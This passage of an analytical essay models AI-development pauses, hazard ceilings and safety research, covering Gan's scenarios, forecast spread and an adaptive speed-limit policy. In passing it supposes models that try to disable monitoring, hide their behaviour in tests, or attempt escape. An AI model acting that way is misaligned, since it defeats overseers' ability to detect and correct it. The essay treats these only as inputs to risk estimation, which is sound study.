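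Running each task twice can help distinguish the explanations. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent completes tasks of a certain length half the time. Both attempts at such a task succeed 33 percent of the time if the hazard falls during the task, 36 percent if it is constant and 43 percent if it rises. The same test is impossible for an AI catastrophe because we can't rerun human history.

### What an uneventful pause shows

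A pause without a catastrophe is some evidence that existing AI systems are safe, but weak evidence that resuming development would be safe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe during a one-year pause is 0.1 percent in one type of world and 2 percent in another, and the two types start out equally likely. After a year without catastrophe, the probability of being in the more dangerous type falls only from 50 to 49.5 percent.

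If resuming development carries a cumulative hazard of 0.1 in the first type of world and 2 in the second, the quiet year lowers the estimated risk of resuming from 48.0 to 47.6 percent. Ten quiet years would lower the probability of being in the second, more dangerous type to 45 percent, and lowering it to 10 percent would take about 116 quiet years.

The evidence from a pause is weak because it concerns w, the hazard of existing systems, while the decision to resume depends mostly on R, the hazard still ahead. If w were the same in both types of world, even a century without catastrophe would provide no evidence about R.

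Surviving further development is more informative, but it is dangerous to attempt. In Gan's scenario, a quarter of the hazard comes in the first half of the capability range. If that holds in both types of world, getting through that half safely would lower the probability of being in the more dangerous type from 50 to 38 percent. But attempting it would carry a 21 percent risk of catastrophe.

Experiments could teach researchers more at much lower risk. Suppose a test would reveal attempts to disable monitoring in 60 percent of the dangerous worlds and 10 percent of the safer ones. Finding no such attempt would lower the probability of danger from 50 to 31 percent, as much as 43 quiet years. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the model doesn't hide its behavior.)

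### Gan's ten versions of safety research

Gan also tests several rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works and when the danger ends. Each rule may delay any level of capability by up to a year, and each pause starts at its best date. The ceiling slows development whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a limit, and moves the freed compute into safety research. The full-speed risk is 75 percent under all ten assumptions, and the table shows how many percentage points each rule adds to or subtracts from that risk.

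| Version | Pause with safety research | Pause with all compute to customers | Hazard ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | −54.8 | −12.3 | −10.5 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | −20.8 | −6.4 | +24.5 |
| Half as productive | −35.0 | −8.2 | +20.8 |
| 1.5 times as productive | −65.5 | −16.7 | −60.1 |
| Productivity triples as capability rises | −55.3 | −13.4 | −65.0 |
| Half of safety knowledge carries over | −41.9 | −9.5 | +1.9 |
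| Learning grows with total compute | −67.8 | −16.6 | −73.7 |
| Safety research also advances capability | −48.7 | −12.3 | +23.9 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after the takeoff | −54.3 | −11.2 | −19.8 |
| State hazard continues at its final level, then declines | −55.5 | −11.8 | −52.3 |

A pause with safety research lowers the risk by about 21 to 68 percentage points across the ten versions. Research a quarter as productive as in the main scenario would still be well above the break-even rate.

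The ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall in the probability of catastrophe. In the main scenario, the ceiling takes effect only at month 13.1. If research is weak, the lab then spends many extra months just below it. The risk over those months can add up to more than the risk from full-speed development, even though no single month is as dangerous as the worst months at full speed.

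The ceiling lowers the risk more if danger continues after the takeoff, because safety knowledge gained late then reduces the risk throughout the dangerous period that follows. In the last version, the ceiling lowers the risk by 52 points instead of 10.

If all ten versions were equally likely, the pause with safety research would lower the risk by 50 points on average. The ceiling would lower it by 21, even though it raises the risk in four versions. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the versions leave out some of the main ways a pause could fail. None includes a rival, and all assume that step hazard is proportional to speed. The range of 21 to 68 points therefore understates the uncertainty about a real pause.

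The ten versions also keep the same balance of state and step hazard during the takeoff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* varies this balance and how much of the danger comes late. In every case, taking compute for safety from capability research removes 22 to 28 percent more hazard per unit of compute than taking it from customers. The estimated risk varies more than this comparison does, so a model may be more useful for choosing between policies than for predicting the risk under any one of them.

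### When the ceiling changes sign

Whether the ceiling raises or lowers risk when research is weak also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. In one version, Gan keeps the models equally dangerous, so weaker research makes full-speed development riskier. In the other, Gan rescales the hazard to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, which requires assuming the models are less dangerous whenever research is less productive.

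The table uses the main scenario's ceiling of 0.0492 a month throughout, without adjusting it to keep the delay within a year. The last row averages the three cases above it.

| Productivity of safety research | Hazard rescaled: full speed | Hazard rescaled: ceiling | Hazard fixed: full speed | Hazard fixed: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 75.0 percent | 64.5 percent | 75.0 percent | 64.5 percent |
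| Half | 75.0 percent | 81.6 percent | 93.5 percent | 88.1 percent |
| A quarter | 75.0 percent | 95.1 percent | 97.9 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Equal chance of each | 75.0 percent | 80.4 percent | 88.8 percent | 83.8 percent |

At half productivity, the ceiling raises the risk if the hazard is rescaled but lowers it if the hazard is fixed. Switching from the rescaled to the fixed hazard increases the cumulative hazard from 1.69 to 2.13 under the ceiling, and from 1.39 to 2.74 under full-speed development. The ceiling's effect changes sign mainly because of this larger increase at full speed, where nothing limits the hazard. The ceiling limits it in every month.

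Whether to keep the hazards fixed or rescale them depends on what the 75 percent forecast already takes into account. Fixed hazards are right for a forecaster who assumed productive research and then learned that it was half as productive, because that person should raise the forecast. Rescaling is better for comparing people who agree on 75 percent but disagree about how much safety research contributes. The ceiling is impractical under either approach when research is weak, since at half productivity it delays development by 25 months with rescaled hazards and 33 months with fixed ones.

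Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk can also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. With rescaled hazards and half productivity, the ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 points if a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, but lowers it by 0.3 points if the takeoff lasts 36 months.

### What evidence can and cannot settle

Published forecasts of the risk of catastrophe vary widely. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, Gan cites Samotsvety's 2022 forecast of 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If a year-long pause cut cumulative hazard by the same proportion in each case, it would lower a risk of 75 percent to 40, 25 percent to 10 and 5 percent to about 2. Someone who gave those three starting risks equal weight would expect the pause to lower the average risk from 35 to 17 percent, and two thirds of that reduction would come from the 75 percent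 forecast.

These forecasts also cover different periods. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability is informative only if its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about deployment are clear. When a precise estimate is impossible, researchers can still ask which assumptions matter and which policies work across a range of plausible conditions. Gan's ten versions are a small example of this approach.

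Data can settle disagreements about some dangers. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the example of asteroids, where scientists can gather enough evidence about the rate of impacts to override their initial assumptions without waiting for a catastrophe. But people who start with different assumptions about an unprecedented AI catastrophe can look at the same evidence and still disagree.

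Developers could still estimate some parts of the hazard:

- **Pause hazard.** They could count escape attempts and other serious incidents involving models already in use. To turn this count into w, they would also need the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. At two incidents a month, a chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a w of 0.002, and a chance of 1 in 100 gives 0.02. Fifty incidents without a catastrophe would be unsurprising either way, with a probability of 95 percent in the first case and 61 percent in the second.
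- **The effect of speed.** Comparing how many serious flaws developers miss under fast and slow release schedules would give some evidence about ζ, the exponent that links speed to step hazard. The companies that release models faster may also be less careful, so a fair comparison would have to separate speed from carelessness.
- **Remaining hazard.** Tests of existing models can reveal trends in dangerous behavior, but most of R comes from models nobody has built. Two hazard curves that are identical until today and completely different afterwards fit the historical record equally well.

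Extending a trend beyond the data can produce enormous errors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses an estimate that takes a trend from data spanning three orders of magnitude and extends it across another seven. If the trend curved slightly downwards instead of staying straight, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

Even repeated tests can mislead if the conditions change. In four experiments, Zhao found that asking two AI models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A failure rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for longer ones, and a safety record from brief tests could understate the risk in the same way.

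The assumed shape of the hazard curve can matter more than any of this evidence. In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilization will collapse beyond recovery within 1,000 years, from any cause. The paper compares three structures: a temporary time of perils, a set of competing risks, and a causal model in which the hazard depends on how capability and governance develop. It updates the estimates using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

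The median probability ranges from about 1 to 49 percent, and nearly all of the spread comes from the choice of structure. The paper treats only natural background risk as empirically identified. The 1 percent figure is for a "post-alignment" case, so part of the gap may come from assuming alignment has succeeded. Still, the result is a good reason to test a pause under several hazard shapes instead of refining the numbers within one.

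### Deciding without knowing the hazard

A regulator who can't estimate an input can look for a policy that works across a range of values. Gan does this for the productivity of safety research, asking under what conditions a regulator could promise both to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month and to delay development by no more than a year.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the limit. At the fitted productivity, a lab using all its compute for safety research would need at least 17.2 months to gain enough protection, and the deadline allows 30. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, even this lab would need more than 30 months, so no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

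If research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, a lab can keep both by following a plan described earlier, in which it does a year of safety research and then returns to the old pace with all spare compute going to safety. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work. The guarantee covers only uncertainty about how productive research is, since it takes the danger of the models as given.

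*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know what an AI firm has learned or exactly what it wants. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm can't reverse an expansion. People learn about it by expanding it, which may do lasting harm, and by waiting, which delays any benefits.

At each date, the regulator works out how far to expand the technology given what is known so far, and caps it at that level. As new information arrives, the cap can rise or stay at the current level, which is a pause. Unlike a pause of fixed length, this policy has no preset end date.

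Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result across everything the firm might know and a range of preferences it might have. The firm in their model has more to gain from success, or less to lose from failure, than society does, so if it chooses to stay below the limit, its caution is good for society too. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing more than the regulator, and society does as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly. With a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a clear reason to replace it partway through.

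However, the guarantee doesn't cover uncertainty about the danger itself. The regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is harmful, and an estimate of how much good or harm it would do at each level. Two regulators with different initial probabilities could set very different caps. The model also includes only one firm and assumes that the cap is enforceable, so it doesn't address competition between rivals.

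In an extension, a harmful technology can become beneficial over time as people develop protections, but higher levels of the technology don't speed up this change. That assumption strengthens the case for waiting early. Bostrom instead assumes a safety windfall, in which researchers make much faster progress once they have AGI. The speed-limit approach could include such a windfall, but the best cap might then rise quickly at first and stop rising later.

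Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI has not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building it. The second reason, which resembles Amodei's, is stronger than the first, because a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about the risk from much more capable systems.
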